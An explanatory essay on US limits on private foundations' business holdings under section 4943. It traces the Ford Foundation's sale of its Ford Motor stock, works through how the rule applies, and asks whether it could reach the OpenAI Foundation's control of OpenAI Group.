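# Limits on foundations' business holdings, the Ford Foundation's sale of Ford Motor, and charities that control AI companies

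## How the Ford Foundation sold Ford Motor, and why Congress limited such holdings

In the United States, a private foundation is a tax-exempt charity that usually gets its money from one donor or a few. It faces stricter rules than a public charity, which avoids those rules, for instance, because the public supplies enough of its support. Since 1969, section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, has penalised private foundations that hold too much of a company. The general limit is 20%, with some exceptions. Eldar and Ørberg note in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026) that the tax on the excess can reach 200%, while other charities face few limits on owning or controlling a company. This difference now matters for AI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the company OpenAI Group PBC.

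The Ford Foundation is the best-known foundation to have parted with a large business holding. It began selling its shares in the carmaker Ford Motor in January 1956, thirteen years before the law, and finished in 1974, five years after it. Its holding was enormous but consisted entirely of nonvoting stock, which carries a claim on a company's profits but, unlike voting stock, no power to elect its directors.

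### Nearly nine-tenths of the company, and no votes

Henry Ford did not much like foundations. According to Abrahamson (2020), in *Control Stock*, he believed that charity bred dependence and that endowments grew slow and conservative. But he liked the idea of selling the company even less. By 1935, Congress had raised the top estate tax rate to 70%, on estates of $50 million or more, which threatened to force his heirs to sell.

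On a lawyer's suggestion, Ford and his son Edsel created the foundation in 1936 and left it most of the company's Class A shares, which had no votes. Gifts to charity were exempt from the estate tax. They left the Class B shares, which had all the votes, to the family. Abrahamson puts the heirs' tax saving at an estimated $321 million.

Accounts differ on how much of the company the foundation received. Abrahamson gives 95%. Pak (2017), a banking historian who has written about the share offering, gives almost 90%, and Time's *The Ford Family Sells* (1955) gives 88%. Time also printed the share counts, which confirm its figure. In 1955 the foundation held 3,089,908 Class A shares. The family held 190,347 Class A shares and all 172,645 Class B shares, and 108 executives held 42,140 Class A shares. The foundation therefore had 88.4% of the 3,495,040 shares. The family had 10.4% and, through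 its Class B shares, all the votes. The 95% figure matches the size of the whole nonvoting class, including the family's and executives' Class A shares.

The foundation owned almost nine-tenths of Ford Motor but could not elect any of its directors. Any links between the two were through people. Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, became president of the company in 1945 and, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, chairman of the foundation's board in 1950. If either organization influenced the other, it was the family's company that influenced the foundation.

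### The sale of January 1956

The foundation's income depended on the dividends Ford Motor paid, which were set by a board the Ford family chose. These could be large, and Time (1954) reported a payment of $86.6 million to the foundation for 1950. But the company paid out only about a quarter of its postwar profits, and Pak writes that the foundation was never quite sure how much it would receive, which made it hard to promise money or plan programmes. The trustees wanted to spread the investment over other companies and to be able to spend some of the capital.

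The foundation's Ford shares were hard to sell because they carried no votes. The New York Stock Exchange did not list nonvoting common stock, and the trustees thought that buyers should have votes and would pay more for shares that carried them. But if the shares gained votes when they were sold, the Ford family would probably lose control of the company. In 1954 the finance committee of the foundation's board met almost 20 times to work out how to sell the shares and what to give the family in return for giving up its monopoly of the votes. In November 1955 the government ruled that the foundation would not owe the 26% capital gains tax, which removed one of the last obstacles, and the trustees announced the sale that month.

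Under the bargain, each old Class A share became 15 new shares, whoever owned it, and each of the family's old voting shares became 21. This gave the foundation 46,348,620 shares and the family about 6.48 million, out of a total that Time put at 53,461,470. The family's stake in the equity rose from 10.4% to 12.1%. Almost all of that increase came from the foundation's stake, which fell from 88.4% to 86.7%. At the offering price, the family's gain was worth nearly $60 million.

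That was probably not a bad deal for the foundation. It gave up roughly one-fiftieth of its holding, so it came out ahead if voting rights and a stock exchange listing raised the value of Ford shares by more than about 2%.

The family also kept a fixed 40% of the votes. The public and the executives, who held the common stock, had the other 60%. The foundation's shares had no votes until it sold them. The family's portion would drop to 30% if it held fewer than 2.7 million of its special shares, and to one vote per share if it held fewer than 1.5 million.

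This guarantee of 40% of the votes made little difference at first, because one vote per voting share would have given the family about 37% right after the sale. It mattered more later because each further sale by the foundation created new voting shares held by outsiders, while the family's 40% stayed fixed. Once the foundation had sold its last share, one vote per share would have left the family with about 12%, assuming the family kept its shares and the company issued no more.

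The trustees first planned to sell 6,952,293 shares, or 15% of the foundation's holding, but ended up offering 10.2 million, or 22% of the holding. The Detroit Free Press described this as 22% more than the original plan, but it is about 46% more. The public paid $64.50 a share from 18 January 1956, the date given on Ford's *Stock Quote* page for investors. The underwriters, who bought the shares to resell them, paid $63, and 10.2 million shares at that price come to $642.6 million. That fits Pak's figure of more than $640 million for the foundation's proceeds. About 300,000 people became part-owners of Ford Motor.

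### From 68% to nothing

After the first sale, the foundation still owned about 68% of the company. It kept selling, partly because it spent more than it earned. Time reported that in one year in the 1960s, the foundation made $241.5 million in grants and spent $94.6 million more than its investment income. By the time McGeorge Bundy issued his first annual report as the foundation's president, its total grants had exceeded its income by more than $1 billion. It had covered the difference from its capital, which Time said was mostly Ford stock.

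Ford Motor split its stock two-for-one in May 1962, so halving a later share count makes it comparable with those from 1956.

| Date | Shares the foundation held | Part of Ford Motor's equity |
|---|---|---|
| 1955, before the exchange of shares | 3,089,908 | 88.4% |
| After the exchange, before the sale | 46,348,620 | 86.7% |
| After the sale of January 1956 | about 36.1 million | about 68% |
| 1960s, after the split of 1962 | 46,284,000 (23.1 million on the 1956 basis) | about 43% |
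| 1969 | uncertain | probably below 43%, above zero |
| 1974 | none | none |

The percentages are calculated from the share counts, and the 43% assumes that the split was the only change in the company's total number of shares. The foundation's stake in 1969 would be the most useful figure, but it is hard to establish. Time's figure of 46,284,000 shares probably dates from the first half of the 1960s, and it implies that the foundation had by then disposed of half of what it owned before the first sale. The end date comes from Wikipedia's article *Ford Foundation*, which dates the foundation's sales of its Ford holdings to between 1955 and 1974.

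### What the Treasury objected to

While the Ford Foundation was selling its Ford Motor stock, other donors were copying Henry Ford. Abrahamson writes that businessmen created hundreds of foundations over the next three decades to avoid taxes and keep control of their companies. At the request of Congress's two tax committees, the Treasury Department (1965) produced a study that drew on a survey of about 1,300 private foundations. About 180 of them owned at least 10% of a class of a company's stock, 109 owned at least 20%, and 40 owned all of it.

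The Treasury's first concern was unfair competition. A company that earned $1 million and wanted to start a subsidiary had about $500,000 left to invest after income tax. If it instead gave the $1 million to a foundation that ran the business, the gift was deductible and the full amount could go into the business. A foundation also had no shareholders pressing for dividends, so its businesses could keep their profits and grow. One foundation-owned newspaper printed seven editions a day and took seven wire services, which no comparable evening paper in the country matched. Its rival had to hold down its own subscription price.

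Profits that a foundation's businesses retained also did not go to charity. One foundation had let almost $9.7 million build up in one subsidiary and more than $5.8 million in another. Another foundation kept a printing business going through five straight years of losses, at charity's expense.

A foundation that controls a manufacturer with 800 employees can also do favours for its donor, such as finding jobs for relatives, and the Treasury saw no practical way for tax inspectors to police that. The directors of a foundation that controlled 26 companies would spend much of their time on the companies, until charity became "an insufficiently considered and mechanically accomplished afterthought".

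In a separate chapter on families, the Treasury described a method nearly identical to the Fords', without naming them. A family creates nonvoting stock, gives it to a foundation, and passes the voting stock to the children. The Treasury worried about dividends, because the family decides whether the company pays any, and a family in a high tax bracket may prefer that it doesn't. One foundation held large blocks of nonvoting stock in two family companies and had never received a dividend from either. The Ford Foundation had done far better on dividends, although it gave away only about $1 million a year until Henry Ford's death in 1947.

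The Treasury proposed that no private foundation should own 20% or more of either a company's votes or the value of its equity, unless the business was substantially related to the foundation's charitable work. It chose 20% because a block of that size very often gives effective control. Since the test covered equity as well as votes, a holding like the Ford Foundation's, with no votes but perhaps 43% of the value, would have failed it.

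### From the report to the Act

Nothing happened for four years. Then, according to Fishman (2020) in *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty*, foundations got caught up in a wider anger about rich people who paid no tax. In January 1969 the Treasury Secretary told Congress that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 owed no income tax. In February, days before the hearings opened, the *New York Times* reported that the Ford Foundation had given $131,000 in grants to eight former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy, who had been assassinated the year before. A congressman from Brooklyn testified that an election opponent had used a private foundation to woo voters. Wright Patman, the Texas congressman who had pursued foundations since 1961, proposed limiting their holdings in any company to 3%.

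Congress set the limit at 20% in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which adopted the core of the Treasury's plan but was stricter in one way that matters for Ford. Section 4943 counts the shares of disqualified persons, such as large donors, foundation managers and their families, against the foundation's limit. The Treasury's plan would have counted only the foundation's own interest and addressed family control separately, by delaying the donor's tax deduction.

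Foundations with existing holdings could take as long as 35 years to sell, under what Abrahamson describes as an elaborate set of rules. Many sold quickly anyway, including the Kresge, Lilly and Robert Wood Johnson foundations. The Peterson Commission, a private body that studied foundations at the time, estimated that 40% of all contributions to foundations had come as controlling blocks of stock, and people in the field expected far fewer new foundations once such gifts lost their appeal. Growth in new foundations was slow in the 1970s, but their number later rose and then soared.

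Critics have long said that the evidence of abuse by foundations was thin. Fishman complains that Patman's reports listed misdeeds, some of them inaccurately, without showing how common they were. Byrnes (2004), in *Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road*, goes further and reads both the 1965 Treasury study and the Peterson Commission as having found insignificant abuse. That seems too strong for the Treasury study, which described "serious faults among a minority" of foundations. But the criticism that the evidence was thin does apply to the study's chapter on business, which counts the foundations that owned large blocks of stock but not how many of those holdings did harm. For evidence of harm, it relies on unnamed examples. The Treasury also acknowledged that some foundation businesses made money, passed it on to charity promptly and gave their donors no private benefit.

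The main reply came from Thomas Troyer, a lawyer who had worked at the Treasury in the mid-1960s. In Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, he argued that the concerns behind the Act went back more than two decades and that its core restrictions had "solid policy justification". The history supports his first claim. In 1950 the Treasury Secretary warned Congress about foundations being used to hide control of businesses. That year the House voted to deny deductions for gifts of family companies to family foundations, but the Senate removed the provision.

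The Treasury's own reasoning is a better defence of the limit than long-standing worry, which doesn't prove widespread harm. The 1950 law had relied on words such as "unreasonable" and "substantial", and the government kept losing in court when it tried to apply them. If inspectors can't sort good holdings from bad ones case by case, a fixed limit may be worth having even if most holdings are harmless, provided that it does little harm to charity. The Treasury thought it would do little, because most foundations owned no businesses and seemed no worse off. This is a respectable argument for a rule, but it doesn't show how much good the rule did.

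### Did the law make Ford sell?

The Ford Foundation sold the first half of its Ford Motor holding before the 1969 Act, when no law required it to sell. The trustees wanted steadier income and money to spend. The common belief that the Act forced the foundation out of Ford Motor is therefore wrong about that half.

The last stage is less clear, because the foundation disposed of some of its shares after 1969. A crude projection suggests that the Act was not needed even then. If the foundation had disposed of half its shares by some point between 1962 and 1966, the same average pace would have used up the rest between 1968 and 1976, a range that includes the actual end in 1974. The deadline also can't have been pressing if foundations in this position had anything close to the Act's maximum of 35 years.

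The law may have kept the foundation from stopping its sales early. Without it, the trustees could have kept 10% or 15% of Ford Motor indefinitely as an ordinary investment. Under the law they could not safely keep even that much, because the family's votes counted against the foundation's 20% limit, and the family alone exceeded that limit as long as it kept its 40%. This holds whatever the foundation's stake was in 1969, so the missing figure is less of a problem. The law may also have affected how the foundation sold. In 1972 the Kresge Foundation offered it 175,000 shares of the Kresge retail company in exchange for Ford stock, and Abrahamson lists the resulting swap among the ways in which foundations adapted to the Act. Habit seems to explain more of the final selling than the law does, though this is a matter of judgement.

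The sale also did not take control of Ford Motor away from a charity, because the foundation had never had control. The Ford Foundation's *1965 annual report* (1965) stated that the foundation neither controlled any business nor was controlled by one, at a time when it still owned a large part of the carmaker. In 1956 the family, not the foundation, gave up 60% of the votes, on terms that left the family in working control.

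Henry Ford II remained a trustee until December 1976, two years after the foundation had disposed of its last Ford Motor shares. He then resigned with a public letter that called the foundation "a creature of capitalism". According to Inside Philanthropy, Joel Fleishman, a scholar of philanthropy, believed that Ford resigned mainly because he regretted the loss of control over the foundation. Ford had helped cause that loss by recruiting trustees from outside the family.

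## How to test a foundation's stake against section 4943

To apply the 20% limit in section 4943, one has to know what kind of charity owns the stake, whether the company counts as a business, and what share of the votes the foundation and its disqualified persons hold together. If their share is too large, one also has to know how long the foundation has to sell and what it owes if it doesn't.

### Which charities and businesses the limit covers

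Most public charities are exempt from the tax, but donor-advised funds are not. These are accounts at a public charity whose donors advise on the grants. Since 2006, *Internal Revenue Code § 4943* has treated them like private foundations, so a donor can't avoid the limit by giving shares to one. The section also applies to some supporting organizations, which are charities that avoid private foundation status because they exist to help another charity. It applies mostly to those with the loosest ties to the charity they help, and the Treasury can exempt one whose holdings fit its charitable purpose.

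The company must also be a business enterprise, which generally means an active trade or business. A business doesn't count if it is functionally related, meaning that its activity itself advances the charity's purpose. The charity's need for the profits isn't enough. The IRS (the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency) also lists as functionally related any business whose workers are nearly all unpaid, shops that sell mostly donated goods, and conveniences such as a museum cafeteria.

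For most companies, the argument will be over whether the business is "substantially related" to the charity's purpose. Eldar and Ørberg write that planners read this standard very broadly under the separate tax on charities' income from unrelated businesses. That practice is relevant here because the idea of an unrelated business in the Treasury's regulation *Business enterprise; definition*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, is based on that tax.

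Program-related investments don't count as business holdings either. Their primary purpose must be charitable, and earning income or making a gain on the price can't be a significant purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception for Program-Related Investments* gives the example of investing in a small business in a run-down city area, owned by members of a disadvantaged minority. The foundation has to vet the recipient, sign a written agreement on the use of the money and collect regular reports, and Eldar and Ørberg think the cost deters many foundations. With a large AI company, the limit on earning income would be a bigger problem than the paperwork, because a foundation that relied on its shares to pay for its grants could hardly claim that income was not a significant purpose.

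The limit also doesn't apply to a business that gets at least 95% of its gross income from passive sources, such as dividends, interest, rent and royalties. This exception doesn't help a foundation that owns an operating business through a holding company, because the regulation treats the foundation as owning its proportionate share of whatever the holding company owns.

A holding can lose its exclusion later. If a functionally related business stops being related, the foundation gets five years to sell, as it would if it had just received the shares as a gift. If a passive business becomes an active one, the regulation treats the change as a purchase by a disqualified person, which usually gives the foundation only 90 days to sell. The foundation can avoid this treatment by showing that it did not control the events behind the change.

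### How to count the votes

For a corporation, the Treasury normally measures voting stock by its power to elect directors. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a foundation owns 20% of a class of shares that elects three of a company's eight directors. The class has 37.5% of the voting power, and the foundation has a fifth of that, or 7.5%. By the same arithmetic, a single share that elected the whole board would carry 100% of the voting power, however small its claim on the profits. These percentages stay the same even if some decisions, such as changing the company's charter, need more than a simple majority.

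Foundations can plan around this measure. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201737003* (2017), a decision for one taxpayer, concerned a company with nonvoting shares and two classes of voting shares, each electing its own directors. The foundation held all of one voting class and wanted to stay at or below 20% of the votes.

Only votes that shares carry now count. Shares that gain votes only if an uncertain event happens, such as the company failing to pay dividends, are nonvoting stock until it does. Nonvoting shares that can convert into voting shares also stay nonvoting until they convert. Warrants and options, which are rights to acquire shares later, don't count as equity. In a partnership, the share of profits replaces votes, so the limit there applies to financial interests as well as control.

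### Whose votes count against the foundation

A foundation may hold up to 20% of a company's votes, minus the percentage held by the foundation's disqualified persons. The IRS's guide to disqualified persons, *IRC Section 4946*, starts with substantial contributors, who are donors that have given more than $5,000, if that is also more than 2% of everything the foundation has received. The foundation's directors, trustees and officers also count. So do the spouses, ancestors and descendants of anyone in these two groups, and the descendants' spouses, but not brothers and sisters. A company counts if these people together have more than 35% of its votes. For this tax only, another foundation also counts if it is under the same control or has essentially the same donors.

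A substantial contributor loses that status only if neither the donor nor the donor's family has given to the foundation or helped manage it for ten years, and the IRS finds the donor's gifts insignificant compared with someone else's.

The 20% limit rises to 35% if the foundation satisfies the IRS that unrelated people have effective control of the company, meaning the real power to direct its management. In a 1981 ruling, the IRS considered a foundation that had 15% of a company's votes and whose disqualified persons had another 20%. Many unrelated individuals held the other 65%. None of them could direct the company alone, and they had no agreement on how to vote. The IRS decided that they did not have effective control. *IRC Section 4943*, an IRS guide for its auditors, says the agency did find effective control where a single outsider held the whole 65%.

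That foundation could keep its whole 15% under the 35% limit but none of it under the 20% limit. A listed company with thousands of small shareholders and no dominant one looks much more like the company in the case that the foundation lost.

A foundation's stake is safe, whatever the disqualified persons own, if the foundation and any related foundations together hold no more than 2% of the company's votes and no more than 2% of the value of all its shares. If their combined holdings exceed either figure, the foundation loses this protection completely. For example, a foundation that holds 3% when its limit is otherwise zero has an excess of 3%, not 1%.

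A foundation may hold any amount of nonvoting stock if disqualified persons, such as its donors and managers, have no more than 20% of the votes, or 35% where outsiders have effective control. It could then own, for example, 90% of a company's value in nonvoting shares. If disqualified persons have more votes than that, the foundation may hold no nonvoting stock beyond the 2% safe harbour. Congress was more lenient here than the Treasury had proposed, but the Ford family's votes would still have put the Ford Foundation over the limit.

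### How long the foundation has, and what it owes

A foundation has five years to sell shares it receives as a gift or bequest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Five-year period to dispose of gifts, bequests, etc*, the period for a bequest generally begins when the estate hands over the shares. Until it ends, the law treats the shares as if a disqualified person held them, so the foundation normally has no excess holdings to tax.

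A foundation can also get five years if the company buys back its own shares, which raises the percentage held by each shareholder who doesn't sell. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation's stake rises from 20% to 22% after the company buys back a tenth of its stock.

A foundation has much less time to sell when a purchase puts it over its limit. If a disqualified person buys the shares, the foundation has 90 days from when it knows or should know about the purchase, or longer if securities law prevents a sale. If the foundation itself buys too many shares, it gets no grace period unless it had no reason to know that a disqualified person had already bought some. In every case it must sell to outsiders, because selling to its donor would not reduce their combined stake.

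The IRS can give a foundation another five years to sell an unusually large gift of diverse or complex holdings. The foundation has to show that it tried hard to sell them but couldn't get a price near market value because of their size and complexity or diversity. Before the first five years end, it must also send a plan for the sale to the IRS and the state attorney general.

The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 202503009* (2025) granted such an extension to a foundation that had inherited a third of a company with offices, other property and a golf course. The founder's son owned the rest. No one would buy a minority stake without a significant discount, so the owners began to liquidate the company, and two properties were still unsold when the five years ended. The ruling is not a precedent. Shares in a single listed AI company would probably not qualify, because they have a market price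 and ready buyers.

Once the time is up, the foundation owes a tax each tax year of 10% of the value of its excess on the day that year when the excess was greatest. The rate was 5% until 2006. If the foundation still has an excess when the IRS assesses this tax or sends formal notice of it, a second tax of 200% applies. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, the agency cancels the second tax if the foundation gets rid of the whole excess during a correction period. It may also cancel the first tax if the foundation had reasonable cause.

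### A worked example

Suppose a family holds 12% of the votes in a $10 billion company. The company has one class of stock, no outsider has effective control, and the family's foundation receives 15% of the shares as a gift. Subtracting the family's 12% from the 20% limit leaves the foundation with a limit of 8%, so it holds 7 percentage points too many, worth $700 million.

The foundation owes no section 4943 tax for five years. If it then still holds all the shares and their price hasn't changed, the first tax is $70 million a year. If it still holds them when the correction period ends, the second tax is $1.4 billion. The second tax and one year of the first total $1.47 billion, on a gift originally worth $1.5 billion.

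Fairly small changes to the facts would remove the excess.

| Change to the example | Family's votes | Foundation's votes | Foundation's limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12% | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| One outsider has effective control | 12% | 15% | 23% | none |
| The family sells 7 points to outsiders | 5% | 15% | 15% | none |
| The foundation's shares carry no votes | 14.1% | none | 5.9% of the votes, plus any amount of nonvoting stock | none |

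In the last row, the family has 12 of the 85 remaining votes, or 14.1%. The foundation keeps all $1.5 billion of its shares but has no say in the company.

Gifts of AI shares show even more clearly that the rule limits foundations' control of companies more than it limits giving. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to donate large portions of their stock once the companies go public, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire*. Donors can deduct the full market value of such stock and avoid tax on their gains.

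If a founder with 10% of the votes in a $500 billion AI company gives 3 percentage points to a family foundation, the founder keeps 7%. The foundation's limit is then 20% minus 7%, or 13%, so it can hold its $15 billion of shares indefinitely. Moving shares from a founder to the founder's own foundation doesn't change their combined votes. As long as the foundation and all its disqualified persons together hold no more than 20%, the founder can give the foundation any part of their stake without creating an excess.

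The founder needs to watch who sits on the foundation's board. If two co-founders with 7% each joined it, disqualified persons would hold 21% of the votes. The foundation's limit would fall to zero, and its entire 3% stake would be excess unless an outsider controlled the company. The foundation would then only have to sell the shares, and it could keep the proceeds for charity.

### The Newman's Own exception

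Since 2018 a private foundation has been able to keep an entire company under one narrow exception. The foundation of the actor Paul Newman had received all of his food company, Newman's Own, which paid all its profits to charity. Adler & Colvin (2018), a law firm, explains that the foundation's time to sell was about to run out. Under the U.S. Code, a foundation in this position owes no tax if it meets these conditions:

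- It holds 100% of the company's voting stock throughout the year, and it bought none of its stake.
- Within 120 days of the end of the year, the company pays it an amount equal to its net operating income, which is what remains after expenses, tax and a reasonable reserve for business needs.
- No substantial contributor to the foundation, or relative of one, is a director, officer, trustee, manager, employee or contractor of the company.
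- Most of the foundation's board members are neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a substantial contributor.
- The company has no outstanding loan to a substantial contributor or a relative of one.

Adler & Colvin doubts that many family foundations can use the exception, because the donor's children often control both the foundation and the business. The exception fits a donor without children who leaves everything to charity.

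President Trump signed the exception into law on 9 February 2018 as part of the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Newman's Own Foundation Pushes Through Exception* (2018). Eldar and Ørberg attribute it to the Philanthropic Enterprise Act of 2017. The earlier date may reflect a first attempt, because the House put a similar provision in its 2017 tax bill but the final law left it out, according to another law firm, Steptoe (2018). The U.S. Code's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, in a version current to August 2026, lists no later amendment to section 4943. The Senate Finance Committee dropped a proposed change from the 2025 tax bill, according to the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies.

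A company can't use the exception if anyone other than the foundation holds voting stock, even an employee with one share. Outside investors could in theory take only nonvoting stock, but the company would still have to pay the foundation an amount equal to its net operating income every year, minus a reasonable reserve. A loss-making AI company would owe the foundation nothing at first, but people invest in such a company for its later profits, and most of those would go to the foundation.

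The other conditions would also be hard to meet. A founder who gave the company to the foundation could not keep working for the company, even as a contractor. A foundation that had paid for any of its shares, for instance by investing in the company early on, would not qualify.

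## Whether the rules apply to the OpenAI Foundation

Section 4943 doesn't limit the OpenAI Foundation for now because it is a public charity, but it could lose that status quite easily. The amount it would then owe depends mostly on how the IRS would treat the stock that lets it appoint the company's board.

### What the Foundation owns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit side into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has a duty to advance a stated mission as well as make money. The charity, OpenAI Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity after the change, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%.

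The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares it gets. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

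The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI quotes parts of the company's charter, under which the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors as long as it keeps this stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue almost any other stock that votes on directors. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock.

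The OpenAI Foundation has about a quarter of OpenAI Group's equity and chooses the whole board, whereas the Ford Foundation had nearly nine-tenths of Ford Motor's equity and no votes. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the OpenAI Foundation could sell all its equity and still control the board. Aguilar and Bracy both belong to a coalition that has campaigned against the restructuring.

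Other shareholders have one check on this power. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, another group of critics, cites a charter provision that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, so Microsoft could block it by also voting against. If a removal succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

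### Why it counts as a public charity

The word "foundation" in the new name has no legal effect, but it led some commentators to think that the charity had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at UCLA Law, argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it remains a public charity. The Foundation's tax return for 2024, the last full year before the restructuring, supports her conclusion.

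A charity passes the public support test if public support makes up at least one third of its total support over five years. Total support consists mainly of gifts and investment income, such as interest, dividends, rent and royalties. Public support includes only the gifts, and each donor's gifts count only up to 2% of total support. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full.

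OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists $7,693,730 in gifts and $1,175,096 in investment income for 2020 to 2024. Total support was therefore $8,868,826, of which the public's share was 86.75%. The 2% cap, about $177,000 per donor, did not reduce that share, so any larger gifts must have come from governments or publicly supported charities.

The Foundation passed easily, but with very little money. It received about $2.7 million of the gifts in 2020, about $5.0 million in 2023, and $4,433 in 2024.

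A year earlier the result had been 98.78%. The charity must have had at least $32 million of public support in 2019 for investment income to be such a small part of the total. That year was in the earlier five-year period but not the later one, so the result can change a lot when a single year of high support drops out.

### How it could lose that status

If public support stayed at $7.7 million, investment income of about $15.4 million over five years would reduce the public's share to one third, and about $69 million would reduce it to 10%. Both amounts are tiny compared with the Foundation's $140 billion in shares. Even less would be needed now, because the gifts from 2020 no longer count. The table assumes that the Foundation has received no new gifts since 2024.

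| Tax year | Years in the test | Public support from before 2025 | Investment income since the start of 2025 that would bring the share to one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2021–2025 | $5,032,269 | about $9.0 million |
| 2026 | 2022–2026 | $5,029,203 | about $9.0 million |
| 2027 | 2023–2027 | $5,027,592 | about $9.0 million |
| 2028 | 2024–2028 | $4,433 | none, because the share is already below 1% |

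The Foundation could raise $75 million by selling about 0.05% of its shares in OpenAI Group. In the bank at 4% interest, that money would earn $9.0 million in three years. A dividend from OpenAI Group would have the same effect as the interest, but a company that needs so much capital is unlikely to pay one soon.

The test leaves out gains on the sale of capital assets, so the Foundation could sell $10 billion of stock, give the money away at once and get the same result as before. If it kept the money, however, the interest would count. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. If just $1 billion of that sat in an account for a year at 4%, it would earn $40 million, more than four times the margin in the table.

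The equity the Foundation received in 2025 should not count as support either, because an exchange of assets is neither a gift nor investment income. Aguilar and Bracy describe the equity as payment for charitable assets the nonprofit gave up, though they complain that no independent appraiser confirmed the price. If the IRS treated the shares as a $130 billion gift from the company, the 2% cap would apply and the public's share of support would fall to about 2%. The Foundation would then have to argue that the shares were an "unusual grant", which the test also excludes.

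How the Foundation paid for its 2025 grants could be a more practical problem. It had net assets of only $14.0 million at the end of 2024 but granted about $41 million in 2025, so it needed at least $27 million more unless it promised to pay some of the grants later. Raising the money by selling shares would not affect the public support test. But if OpenAI Group donated the $27 million, most of the gift would not count as public support because it came from a single donor. The public's share for 2025 would then be about 17%, even before counting any interest earned that year.

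A charity whose public support falls below one third of its total support can still pass with 10% if it meets the facts-and-circumstances test. It has to show that it is set up to keep attracting money from the public or from government. The Treasury also considers who gives the money and whether the board represents the public. A charity that received $4,433 in gifts in 2024 and has nearly the same board as a company would have trouble meeting this test. The main alternative test would not help a charity with high investment income, because it allows no more than a third of support to come from that source.

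A charity that passes in one year keeps its status for the next year, so it becomes a private foundation only after failing two years in a row. Because the Foundation passed in 2024, it keeps its status through 2025. To keep it for 2026, it must pass in either 2025 or 2026. Even if it passes every year through 2027, it would become a private foundation in 2029 unless it receives new public gifts.

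The Foundation can prevent this by raising $1 of public support for every $2 of investment income. If it earned $1 billion of interest over five years, it would need $500 million of public support, and only the first $30 million from each private donor would count. Seventeen very rich donors could supply that. A large AI company could plausibly have that many around it, though gifts from so few people would be weak evidence of broad public support.

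The test also gives the Foundation a reason not to diversify, because holding nearly everything in one company keeps it outside section 4943. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that critics want it to spread its assets in case AI valuations fall. If it moved a tenth of its OpenAI equity into ordinary shares that paid 1.5% a year in dividends, it would receive about $210 million a year. That income would almost certainly make it a private foundation, and so subject to section 4943, unless it also raised about $105 million a year from the public.

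### What the tax would be on the equity

If the Foundation became a private foundation and its ordinary shares carried votes in proportion to its equity, it would have 26% of the votes, 6 percentage points over the 20% limit. The excess shares were worth about $32 billion at the end of 2025. The first tax would be about $3.2 billion a year, and the second would be about $65 billion.

The excess would be larger if disqualified persons also held shares. The Foundation's directors are disqualified persons, so any shares the company gave to Sam Altman, its chief executive and a Foundation director, would reduce the limit. If Microsoft were also a disqualified person, its 27% stake would use up the whole limit, all $140.2 billion of the Foundation's equity would be excess, and the first tax would be about $14 billion a year. But Microsoft got its stake by investing in the company, which is different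 from donating to the charity that controls it, so its shares probably don't count unless it also made large donations to the nonprofit.

The Foundation would have no excess holdings under the higher limit of 35%, but that limit applies only if outsiders have effective control of the company. The IRS counts control "whether or not actually exercised", so the Foundation could not qualify by promising not to use its control over the board.

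The company could also remove the excess by issuing new shares. If it increased the total number of shares by 30% and the Foundation bought none of the new ones, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 20%. The company has begun the paperwork for a stock market listing, which might provide some of that increase. But a higher share price would make any remaining excess more expensive. If the company were worth $1 trillion, which Aguilar and Bracy give as a possible figure, each percentage point would be worth $10 billion.

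It isn't clear how long the Foundation would have to sell. It did not receive its equity as an ordinary gift, and its shares would exceed the limit because its tax status changed, not because it acquired more. The closest comparison is a functionally related business that stops being related, which a foundation has five years to sell. The Foundation would have a good argument for the same treatment.

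If the OpenAI Foundation were classed as a private foundation, it would also have to pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year. On its equity alone, that would be about $7 billion, some 170 times the $41 million it granted in 2025.

### What if only the Class N stock votes?

The $32 billion figure depends on holders of ordinary shares electing directors, which they apparently don't do under the present charter. Since the Treasury normally measures votes by the power to elect directors, the Class N stock would carry all or nearly all of the votes. Other shareholders' right to remove directors shouldn't make much difference, because it doesn't let them choose the replacements.

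It is slightly uncertain whether Class B stock has, or could get, a vote on directors, so "nearly all" is safer than "all". The company normally needs the Foundation's approval to issue stock that votes on directors, but it can issue Class B stock in acquisitions without that approval. The exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no such vote and could never get one.

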